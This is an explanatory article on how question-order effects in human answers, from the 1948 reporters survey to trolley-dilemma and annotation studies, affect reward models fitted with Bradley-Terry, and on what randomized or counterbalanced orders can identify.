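# Averaging human preferences over randomized question orders: what it identifies and when it means something

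## What is a question-order effect, and how do reward learners handle it?

A question-order effect is a change in people's answers to one question caused by asking them another question first. Survey researchers have run experiments on such effects since the 1940s. The effects also matter in machine learning, because many AI systems now take their goals from human answers. A *reward learner* infers a numerical reward function from such answers, usually choices between two options. People make these choices one after another, so a designer concerned about order effects can vary the order from person to person and average the results.

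The best-known example comes from a 1948 survey in the United States. Interviewers asked whether the country should let communist reporters in to gather news for their papers at home, and whether a communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in. Some respondents heard the question about communist reporters first, and others heard it second. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the results in 1950. According to Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, 37% would admit communist reporters when that question came first, and 73% would when it came second. (Retellings often print 36% and date the survey to 1950.) Support for letting American reporters in is usually given as 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. The common explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for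 their own side feel bound by fairness to grant it to the other.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* prints counts from 344 of their respondents. The 1980 percentages below come from these counts, with the columns read according to Smith's text, which contradicts his column headings.

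| Would admit | 1948, asked first | 1948, asked second | 1980, asked first | 1980, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters | 37% | 73% | 57% | 76% |
| American reporters | 90% | 66% | 83% | 66% |

The gap for communist reporters shrank from 36 points to 19, though the later figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way because there were so few respondents. In both surveys, American reporters had much more support than communist reporters among answers to the opening question, but less among answers to the follow-up. An analyst who used only one set of answers would therefore rank the two groups differently depending on which set it was.

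Survey researchers call this set-up a split-ballot experiment. They give comparable groups of people different versions of a questionnaire and compare the answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that the main limit of this method is that it can show that answers to an opinion question depend on the questionnaire, but usually cannot identify the best version. This is because an opinion question, unlike one about hourly pay, has no true answer that another source could supply in theory. They also note that many experiments have found no order effect, even between closely related questions.

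The 37% and the 73% are *order-conditional preferences*, meaning preferences that a person or a population expresses when the questions come in a particular order. Most reward learners have no way to record the order.

### From answers to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward signal and an agent learns to maximise it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative that developers now use for large language models, robots and game-playing agents. People give feedback on examples of behaviour, often by comparing two of them. A reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent then learns to maximise the reward it predicts.

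A comparison for a language model normally consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows five- and eight-point scales on which annotators mark how strongly they prefer one response. Developers have often reduced these marks to a binary signal, one response chosen and one rejected, before training the reward model. The chosen response may still be poor, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

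The usual bridge from these binary records to a numerical reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each option a reward r and sets

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))].

In other words, the log-odds of choosing a over b equal the difference of their rewards. If r(a) = 1.5 and r(b) = 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people choose a over b about 73% of the time. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. If a third option c has a reward of −0.5, the model predicts that people also choose b over c about 73% of the time. It must then predict that they choose a over c about 88% of the time, because those rewards differ by 2.

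A reward learner runs this calculation backwards, looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the comparisons. With only two options and no other constraints, the reward of a minus the reward of b equals the logarithm of the ratio between the share who chose a and the share who chose b.

The journalists survey can serve as a very small training set with two options, "admit communist reporters" and "refuse them". The model gives admitting them a reward 0.53 below refusing when fitted to the people who heard the question about communist reporters first, and 0.99 above when fitted to those who heard it second. If the two groups are the same size and the learner pools them, 55% are in favour and the reward for admitting them is 0.20 above refusing.

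The formula has no term for a person's earlier answers. When two records show opposite choices on the same pair, the model treats the disagreement as chance variation around one reward difference. The records could come from two people with settled, opposite views, or from two people who would both have chosen differently if the questions had come in the other order.

Lambert warns of several distortions in preference data, including sycophancy (preferring responses that agree with the user), a preference for long answers, and a tendency to choose a response based on its opening words. Question order is not one of them, but he notes that researchers have not studied well how small interface changes affect users. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders will therefore rarely be able to learn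 the order in which annotators saw their comparisons.

Designers of preference datasets cannot always fully control the question order. When annotators compare responses at every turn of a conversation, the conversation traditionally continues from the response they chose. Each choice therefore determines what the next comparison contains, so designers cannot shuffle the turns without changing the questions.

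### Question order and option order

*Question order* is the sequence in which a person receives questions. *Option order* is the sequence of responses within a single question, such as which one appears on the left of the screen or which one the interviewer reads out first. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) studied option order for responses that have no natural sequence, and Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, sets it aside as "related but distinct". Its effects can be small. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments on four simple questions read aloud, in which the alternative mentioned first gained around 2%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

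Averaging is easy to illustrate with option order. Suppose 70% of annotators choose response a when it is on the left and 50% choose it when it is on the right. If half of them see each layout, the pooled figure is 60%. Both halves read the same prompt and the same two responses, so it is fairly natural to treat the layout as incidental and the 60% as the answer with the layout's effect removed.

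That reasoning is harder to apply to question order. Someone who reaches a question second has already thought about another topic and committed to an answer on it. The effect of an earlier question on the answer to a later one is called *carryover*, and it can depend on what the person said the first time. For example, in Smith's counts from the 1980 reporters experiment, 22% of people who would refuse communist reporters favoured admitting American reporters when the communist question came first, against 40% when the American question came first. Among people who would admit communist reporters, nearly everyone favoured admitting the Americans under both orders (99% and 96%). Smith cautions that the order also shifted the answers to the communist question, so the groups of refusers under the two orders differ in make-up.

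A question's position can also affect answers, separately from carryover. Respondents may become more open as an interview goes on, or get tired and answer carelessly, regardless of what the earlier questions were about. Smith judges the evidence for both to be thin, but thinks it suggests slight effects. A design that balances question positions can still leave carryover unbalanced.

### Ways of varying the order

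The simplest method is *randomization*. Each person gets an order drawn at random from an *order distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible order. Usually all orders are equally likely. Randomization balances the orders only in the long run. Four questions have 24 possible orders, and if 30 people each draw one at random, about seven orders will go unused on average.

*Counterbalancing* balances the question orders by design. In *full counterbalancing*, every possible order occurs equally often. The journalists survey needed only two orders, but the number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of questions. Five questions need 120 orders and ten need 3,628,800, far more than the number of participants in most studies.

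A *Latin square* needs only as many orders as there are questions, and each question appears once in each position. For questions A, B, C and D, one Latin square is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. This doesn't balance which questions are next to each other. B comes directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly after C or D, so if A affects the answers to B, it will do so in most of the orders.

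A *balanced Latin square* also evens out the neighbours. For four questions these orders suffice:

- ABDC
- BCAD
- CDBA
- DACB

Each question again takes each position once. There are twelve ways for one question to come directly after another (AB, AC, AD, BA and so on), and each occurs exactly once.

With the questions numbered 1 to 4, the first order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Counting round a circle on which 1 follows 4, the steps between neighbours are one, two and three places. Adding 1 to every entry, three times in turn, gives the other three orders. Across the four orders, each step size starts once from each question, so every ordered pair of neighbours appears once. The same method works for any even number of questions. For an odd number, the standard construction uses two squares, and so twice as many orders as questions.

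| Design for four questions | Orders | Times each question takes each position | Times each question directly follows each other question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed order | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Latin square ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC | 4 | 1 | 0 or 3 |
| Balanced Latin square | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Full counterbalancing | 24 | 6 | 6 |

Because the balanced square uses only four of the 24 orders, question C comes second only after B, so researchers get no data on C when it comes second after A or D. In practice, researchers often combine the methods by choosing a counterbalanced set of orders and then assigning people to those orders at random.

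### An average of what?

Whichever plan the designer picks, a learner that pools the answers learns an *order-averaged preference*, which is the average of the choice rates under each order, weighted by a stated order distribution. If p(o) is the share of people who choose option a under order o, and w(o) is the share of people who get that order, the order-averaged preference is the sum of w(o) × p(o) over all orders.

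The designer chooses how to weight the two question orders, and in the journalists survey that choice can change the verdict. Equal groups give 55% for admitting communist reporters. If four people in five had heard the communist question first, the pooled figure would have been 0.8 × 37% + 0.2 × 73%, or about 44%, and the fitted reward would have favoured keeping the reporters out. A larger sample would let the learner estimate each figure more precisely, but it would not bring them closer together. The designer would still have to explain what preference 55% or 44% of the population is supposed to hold.

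## How large are question-order effects in human judgments?

The choice of weights matters only if people answer differently under different orders, and the size of that difference varies widely between experiments. In several studies of closely related questions, the gap was between 10 and 25 percentage points, while one experiment with hundreds of participants found no effect. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and moral dilemmas, with much less from the response comparisons used to train reward models.

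### Detecting an order effect

Researchers detect an order effect with a split-ballot experiment that randomly assigns the question order. Suppose half of the sample answers question A and then question B, and the other half answers B and then A. The order effect on B is the share of the first group who say yes to B minus the share of the second group who do. If the difference is too large for chance to explain, it must come from the order.

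Asking the same person the questions in both orders rarely works. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* notes in its review of order effects that someone who answers A, then B, then A again will typically repeat their first answer to A. They may remember it, so researchers usually give each order to different people and compare the answers.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 50% choose an option under one order and 60% choose it under the other. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with a test that would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if there were no effect (the 5% level). The usual approximation is

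n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two shares and n is the number of people per order. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the researcher needs roughly 390 people per order.

| Shares under the two orders | People per order | People in total |
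|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 186 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 776 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 3,130 |

Many experiments are much smaller than this. With 50 people per order, the chance of detecting the ten-point effect is only about 17%. Even if the share is the same in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −20 to +20 points, so the null result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. A difference has to reach about 19 points to be significant at this sample size, so any significant estimate of the ten-point effect in the correct direction will be nearly double its real size or more.

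In a long questionnaire, any question might affect any other, so 20 questions give 20 × 19 = 380 possible effects. A researcher who tests all of them at the 5% level should expect about 19 false positives even if order makes no difference. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting the ten-point effect would then take about 1,070 people per order instead of 390.

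Complete randomization makes order effects even harder to detect. In a random sequence of 20 questions, B comes directly after A for only one person in 20. To detect a ten-point effect of having A directly before B, a researcher would need around 200 such people, or about 4,000 participants in total. This is one reason most experiments test a few pairs of questions that the researchers already suspect affect each other. The effects they find may be larger than those between two questions picked at random.

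### Surveys that ask two questions in both orders

A single earlier question can noticeably change an answer. In a December 2008 poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% of respondents who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States, compared with 78% of those who had not.

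Other pairs of questions show no such effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity, varying whether Germany or Europe came first. They found no evidence that the order changed the answers. If the panel was split evenly between the two orders and the questions had been yes-or-no, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of nine to ten percentage points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a five-point gap. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect on these two questions, but weaker evidence against a small one.

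The largest collection of such experiments comes from Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They analysed 70 experiments from national surveys in the United States, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants. In each one, a random half of the participants answered question A and then question B, and the other half answered them the other way round. The researchers wanted to know whether the order effects followed a particular pattern, which they call the quantum question equality, or *QQ equality*:

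p(A yes, then B no) − p(B no, then A yes) = −[p(A no, then B yes) − p(B yes, then A no)].

Moving the terms around makes the meaning clearer:

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B no, then A yes) + p(B yes, then A no).

The left side is the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other when A comes first, and the right side is the same share when B comes first. The QQ equality therefore predicts that the order can change which question gets the yes, but not the share of people who give different answers to the two questions.

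Wang and her colleagues derived this prediction from a model that uses mathematics from quantum theory. In the model, answering one question changes the mental state from which the person answers the next. According to Inside Science, Wang stresses that her team does not claim the brain is a quantum computer.

The surveys fit the prediction closely. If the equality holds, plotting the two differences in the first equation against each other, with one point for each of the 70 experiments, should give a straight line through zero with a slope of −1. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), who both worked on the original study, report a correlation of −0.82. The 1980 repeat of the journalists survey also comes close to the pattern. About 10% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions under one order, and 13% did under the other.

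The QQ equality doesn't show that people have answers that are independent of question order. If they did, each of the four combinations of yes and no would have to be as common under one order as under the other. The QQ equality only requires the combined share of the two mixed combinations, yes to one question and no to the other, to be the same under both orders.

An invented population shows the difference. Suppose 60% of people favour both of two policies, A and B, while 20% favour only A and 20% favour neither. Some people want to look balanced, so a quarter of those who hold the same view on both policies reverse their second answer. The answers then come out like this:

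| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 80% | 70% |
| Yes to B | 50% | 60% |
| Yes to A, no to B | 35% | 25% |
| No to A, yes to B | 5% | 15% |
| Different answers to A and B | 40% | 40% |

The QQ equality holds exactly, since 35 − 25 = −(5 − 15), but support for each policy differs by ten points between the two orders. Everyone in this population has a settled view, which they give when a policy comes first, so the settled levels of support are 80% for A and 60% for B. Averaging the two orders would give 75% and 55%. The same table could also come from people who had no view on either policy and made up their answers on the spot, in which case there would be no settled levels to find. The equality can't distinguish these two cases.

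The example also shows that ordinary probability can produce the equality, so the equality alone is not proof of a quantum model. Balancing is only one possible explanation, and Busemeyer and Wang report that traditional models, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it, fail to explain the 70 surveys. However, *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the standard quantum model cannot explain both why order changes people's answers and why they repeat an earlier answer when asked again.

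For a reward learner, the more practical limitation is that the equality seems to hold only when the two questions are adjacent. Inside Science reported that, as the team had predicted, the pattern did not appear in a survey that put a third question between them. Annotators may make dozens of other comparisons between two related ones, and we can infer little about those cases from a rule about adjacent questions.

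### Moral dilemmas in different orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that order effects on judgments about moral dilemmas were similar in size for professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They then ran a larger study to test whether specialist knowledge, settled opinions or careful reflection would reduce the effects.

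For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged, in random order, two versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five others from a runaway boxcar. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

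| Dilemma | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Order affected the ratings of all three dilemmas, but Switch ratings changed the most. A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so people on average rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good when they saw Switch first and very slightly bad when they saw it after Push or Drop. The average Switch rating across both orders was 3.7.

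The shift in Switch ratings also changed how often people rated two dilemmas the same. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. People who have just condemned pushing someone seem to judge Switch similarly, whereas people who have just approved of Switch still tend to condemn pushing. One question can therefore strongly affect answers to another without being affected as much itself.

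Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the other academics. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on each dilemma, but the researchers found no evidence that this reduced the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with the dilemmas, had expertise on them, or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

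The order effect looked larger among professors who specialise in ethics. The share who rated their two dilemmas equally rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. But this was one of several subgroup comparisons, there were only 99 specialists, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman caution against reading much into it.

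The evidence that order changes people's general principles is also weaker. After the dilemmas, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when they had seen Switch first and 46% when they had seen it second. This difference did not reappear in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%.

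The second study differed from the first in several ways, including the reflection instructions and the use of Drop. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research took part under the most similar conditions. Among them, 55% endorsed the doctrine under one order and 54% under the other, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −26 to +23 points. If the original 16-point effect were real, a comparison with 66 participants would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting it. The full sample of philosophers gives stronger evidence, with an interval from −12 to +6 points, although it mixes conditions.

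These dilemmas are unusual and deliberately difficult, so we can't infer from the results how much order would affect a choice between two summaries of a news article. But the results make it unsafe to assume that hiring experts, or asking annotators to think carefully, will eliminate order effects.

### The order of items and questions in annotation

Annotation is closer to reward learning because the answers become training data. Order can affect those answers when an annotator answers several questions about the same item, such as whether a post is hateful and whether it is offensive. It can also affect them when an annotator answers the same question about a long sequence of items, because each item can affect the judgment of the next.

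In 2022, Jacob Beck and colleagues studied the first kind of order by having annotators label tweets for hate speech and offensive language (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023). Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when the offensive-language question came first. The share of tweets they found offensive hardly changed, at 35.4% and 33.8%. When both questions appeared on one screen, the figures were 41.3% for hate speech and 40.0% for offensive language. Showing the questions together therefore affected the offensive-language labels more than reversing the question order did.

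*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes what is probably the same data collection, with 1,007 annotators and 20 tweets. Labels from the same annotator are not independent. If one annotator's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, 20 labels from that person carry about as much information as seven labels from seven different people. The 390 in the sample-size calculation therefore refers to people, so an annotation team can't reach it by giving each person more items.

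In 2024, Beck and colleagues reported that the order of items also affects judgments of hate speech and offensive language. This was an early result for modern annotation work, although search engine researchers had raised the same concern decades before.

In 1988, Eisenberg and Barry had each assessor read descriptions of 15 documents and rate each document's relevance to a topic. Some assessors saw the most relevant documents first and others saw them last. According to *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022), assessors avoided very high and very low ratings at the start, perhaps to save them for later documents, so they tended to underrate the best documents when those came first. Another experiment found no order effect with either 5 or 75 documents, and its researchers suspected that people judging 75 were too tired to answer carefully. An order effect measured in a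 short session may therefore not appear in a long one. It may also not appear when people choose between two responses, because they have no extreme scores to save.

More recent annotation projects report order effects mainly as a side issue. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts by how subjective they were. One annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave lower scores to the texts that followed. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so the researchers suggest that order may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. This impression is a useful clue, but it doesn't give the size of the effect.

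*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in computer science papers, checked for changes over time more directly. Two annotators labelled examples of the device, with "annoying" as one possible label, and judged 80 items twice without being told which were repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 items and the other for 67. Most of the changes looked like ordinary inconsistency, because the first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times.

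The second annotator's use of "annoying" rose from 5.6% of recent papers' items in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The annotator labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch, which suggests that the annotator's standard changed between sessions rather than gradually during them. Because the items came in random order, such a change should affect all groups of papers about equally. Comparisons between the groups are therefore more reliable than the overall percentage. With only two annotators, though, the study can't show how common such changes are.

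*Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive and hateful language, lists item order among the influences it does not account for. Some of the apparent disagreement between annotators in such data could come from seeing the items in different orders.

### What is missing from preference data

Preference data could have similar problems on a longer timescale. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material may gradually change what raters prefer. For example, someone who has read many messages about abuse or self-harm might begin to favour responses that offer immediate emotional support. They propose ways to look for such a change but do not measure drift in any real rater, within or between sessions.

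Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which rewards depend on the rater's state. A reward learner that isn't given the state will fit the average over the states in its data. In an example they describe as illustrative, 20% of labels come from raters in a changed state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain response. The overall rate then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. If it was 50% before, the fitted reward difference goes from zero to about 0.12. As with the two orders of the journalists survey, collecting more data would not remove the shift.

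Shuffling the comparisons would solve only part of this problem. It would keep the same comparisons from always coming at the end of a session, when raters may be most tired or upset. But if most raters' answers shift in the same direction as they work, the shift will remain in the pooled answers, spread over all the comparisons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to test whether preference for unconditional support grows as raters see more distressing content. This would require records of individual raters that companies keep private. Their planned pilot study would instead give 200 prompts to three public versions of a language model from different stages of training and measure the emotional style of the responses. Even a clear difference between the versions would not show that the raters' state caused it, since the stages also differ in their training data and methods.

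They say direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and their description of the available datasets helps explain why. These datasets often record when people made their choices, but they don't reliably identify the raters and usually don't record what each rater saw before. An outside researcher therefore can't compare the same choice under different orders.

None of the experiments in this section measured how choices between AI responses changed when randomly assigned groups saw the same comparisons in different orders, so we can't tell from them how large order effects are in reward-learning data. Their closest estimate is the seven-point difference in hate speech labels, but it comes from yes-or-no labels about tweets. To test this directly, a company or research team would need to choose a few comparisons in advance, vary what came before them, and collect several hundred people's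 answers to each comparison under each order.

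## What does randomizing the order identify?

A design *identifies* a quantity if unlimited data from it, together with stated assumptions, would determine the quantity's value. Randomizing the question order identifies the rate at which a population chooses an option under each order used, and therefore any average of those rates. It does not identify how many people would have answered differently under another order.

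### Potential answers

To analyse randomized experiments, statisticians use *potential outcomes*, the results a person would have under each possible treatment. Here the treatment is the question order. Let Y_i(q, s) be the answer person i would give to question q if the questions came in order s, coded 1 for option a and 0 for option b.

In the journalists survey, each respondent has two potential answers to the question about communist reporters, one for each order. A respondent might refuse to admit them when that question comes first, but admit them after answering the question about American reporters. If option a is "admit", this person has Y_i(communist, communist first) = 0 and Y_i(communist, American first) = 1.

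The notation allows earlier questions to affect a later answer in any way, including through fatigue or a wish to stay consistent with earlier answers. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) uses a similar set-up for surveys in which people repeatedly choose between two immigrants or two election candidates. To study carryover, it lets each choice depend on all the pairs the person has seen so far.

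Two assumptions simplify the notation. The first is that a person's answers don't depend on the order other people receive, which could fail if annotators discuss their work. The second is that later questions don't affect earlier answers, which *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2026) calls "no anticipation". This second assumption is reasonable when people see one question at a time, but not when they can look ahead or go back and change an answer. With four questions and no anticipation, the 24 orders leave only 16 histories for each question: one with nothing before it, three with one earlier question, six with two and six with three.

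Let m(q, s) be the average of Y_i(q, s) over everyone in the population, including people who never receive order s. This is the order-conditional choice rate. If π(s) is the probability that an order distribution π gives to order s, the *order-averaged choice rate* is

M(q; π) = Σ_s π(s) × m(q, s).

### Why random assignment is enough

The argument has four steps:

1. Take the people who received order s. Their recorded answers to question q are their potential answers Y_i(q, s), because s is the order they got.
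2. A random draw decided who received s, so it had no connection with what anyone would have said. In a large sample, the average of Y_i(q, s) in this group therefore matches its average in the whole population, m(q, s).
3. The same holds for every order that had some chance of being drawn.
4. Multiplying each rate by π(s) and adding up gives M(q; π).

In symbols, with S_i for the order that person i received and Y_i for the recorded answer to q, the first two steps are

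E[Y_i | S_i = s] = E[Y_i(q, s) | S_i = s] = E[Y_i(q, s)] = m(q, s).

The average can use a different distribution of orders from the experiment. Suppose half of 1,000 people received each order, and an analyst wants an average that gives 80% of the weight to the first order and 20% to the second. The analyst can multiply answers from the first order by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and answers from the second by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This requires no new interviews, but the unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 735 equally weighted ones. The data don't determine which weights the analyst should use.

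An experiment can identify the average well even when it has almost no data on any single order. If 1,000 people each answer ten questions in a random order, the chance that even two of them share an order is only about 13%, so the rate for each order can't be estimated usefully. The pooled rate is still correct on average, because every answer comes from a random person under a random order.

Randomization can also fail after people are assigned an order. If one order makes more people quit halfway, those who finish under the two orders are no longer comparable. The same problem arises when an analyst groups people by an earlier answer that the order may have changed, which is why Smith warned against comparing the refusers in the 1980 reporters experiment. In *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) call this kind of distortion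 post-treatment bias.

The data identify less when nobody receives one of the orders. Blackwell and colleagues discuss a Kenyan experiment in which people heard a campaign speech and said whether they would support the candidate. Some answered a question about the security of their land rights before the speech, and others after it. If everyone had answered the land question first, the data could not have ruled out that asking it first turned every supporter into an opponent and vice versa. Blackwell and colleagues consider this unlikely, but ruling it out would require an assumption about how people react to the question.

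### What one answer per person leaves open

A person can answer a question for the first time under only one order. This is an instance of the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a medical example from *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a patient receives the standard treatment and lives another four years, so her doctors never learn that she would have died after one year with the new surgery.

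Asking again doesn't solve the problem, because it creates a new order. If a respondent answers the communist question, then the American question, then the communist question again, the last answer may differ from the one they would have given if the American question had come first. In medicine, researchers often leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off. But the memory of an earlier question may not fade in the time allowed, and Blackwell and colleagues cite evidence that some effects of earlier material in a survey last for weeks. After a longer gap, the person may have changed their mind for other reasons.

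The order-averaged choice rate averages over both people and question orders. The 55% in the journalists survey is the chance that a randomly chosen American, asked in a randomly chosen order, would have agreed to admit communist reporters, which may differ from the share of Americans who held that view.

Three invented populations show how much this figure can leave out. In each, half of the people receive order 1 and half receive order 2.

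| Population | Choose a under order 1 | Choose a under order 2 | Pooled rate | People whose answer depends on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same flip: everyone chooses a under order 1 and b under order 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Divided: half always choose a and half always choose b | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Opposite flips: half choose a only under order 1, and half choose a only under order 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

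A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers would give a and b equal rewards in all three populations. An analyst who has recorded the order can recognise the same-flip population, because it chooses a 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other.

Recording the order doesn't distinguish the divided population from the one with opposite flips. In a random sample from either population, a quarter of the records would be "order 1, chose a", a quarter "order 1, chose b", and likewise for order 2. Any statistic calculated from these records has the same distribution in both cases, so a larger sample wouldn't help distinguish them. Even if Höhne and Goerres had surveyed millions of Germans and found identical averages under both orders, the order might still have moved many people in opposite directions.

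The gap between two rates gives a minimum for the number of people affected. *Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments* (Choi, 2024) gives an example with 100 people, in which 80% of the treated group and 40% of the untreated group have an outcome. The treatment may have affected 40 people, producing the outcome in all of them. The group averages would be the same if it had affected 80, producing the outcome in 60 and preventing it in 20.

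In the 1948 journalists survey, ignoring sampling error, at least 73 − 37 = 36% of respondents would have changed their answer if the order had changed. At most 90% would have, because 37% and 73% add up to 110%, so at least 10% must have been willing to admit communist reporters under both orders. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the corresponding limits for effects measured on a numerical scale. The survey data can't narrow the range from 36% to 90% without a further assumption. If the order effect was *monotone*, meaning that it moved everyone it affected in the same direction, the share is 36%. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use an assumption of this kind to estimate preferences.

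Information about the respondents can sometimes reveal opposite effects. Ham and colleagues reanalysed a survey in which 1,396 Americans each compared five pairs of hypothetical immigrants. On average, coming from Mexico rather than Europe seemed to make little difference. Ham and colleagues then used a test that also looks for effects limited to certain respondents or certain kinds of immigrant, and found some evidence of a difference (p = 0.042). An analyst could look for order effects in the same way, for instance by comparing the two orders separately for younger and older annotators. This would reveal opposite effects if the order moved the two age groups in opposite directions, but not if the effects were mixed evenly within each group.

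With stronger assumptions, group differences can even identify how many people would switch. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, show how. Suppose that 30% of younger annotators choose a under order 1 and 41% do under order 2, while the figures for older annotators are 60% and 62%. Let u be the share of people choosing b under order 1 who would choose a under order 2, and let v be the share of people choosing a under order 1 who would still choose a under order 2. If u and v are the same for both age groups, then

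0.41 = 0.70u + 0.30v and 0.62 = 0.40u + 0.60v.

The solution is u = 0.2 and v = 0.9, so 20% of those who choose b under order 1 would switch, as would 10% of those who choose a. This result relies on the questionable assumption that age has no further connection with switching. Shahn and Madigan argue that such an assumption can hold exactly only in unusual settings, and recommend checking how the results change when it fails.

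Each person answers several questions under one order, so the data identify the joint distribution of answers within that order, such as the share of people who say yes to A and then no to B. The QQ equality relies on such shares. The data can't identify how a person's answers under one order relate to the answers that same person would give under another.

### When a few orders can stand in for all of them

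A Latin square identifies the average over its own few orders, but a designer may want the average over all n! orders of n questions. The two averages agree if order effects are simple enough.

Suppose the choice rate for question q is a base rate, plus a shift that depends on its position, plus a shift that depends on the question directly before it. Across all n! orders, q takes each position in 1/n of them. It comes directly after each other question in 1/n of them, and has nothing before it in the remaining 1/n. The average over all orders is therefore

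base rate + (1/n) × (sum of the position shifts) + (1/n) × (sum of the predecessor shifts).

A balanced Latin square evens out both positions and neighbours, so it also gives every shift a weight of 1/n and produces the same average. An ordinary Latin square guarantees this only for the position shifts.

The agreement may not hold when an effect depends on a longer history or on a combination of position and predecessor. The next table uses the four-question designs from earlier, the ordinary Latin square (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) and the balanced square (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB). Each row is a hypothetical case in which one condition raises the choice rate for question C by 12 percentage points and nothing else affects it. The entries are the resulting increases in the average, in percentage points.

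| Condition that raises the rate for C | All 24 orders | Ordinary Latin square | Balanced Latin square |
|---|---|---|---|
| C comes last | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B comes directly before C | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B comes first and C second | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A and D both come somewhere before C | 4 | 3 | 6 |
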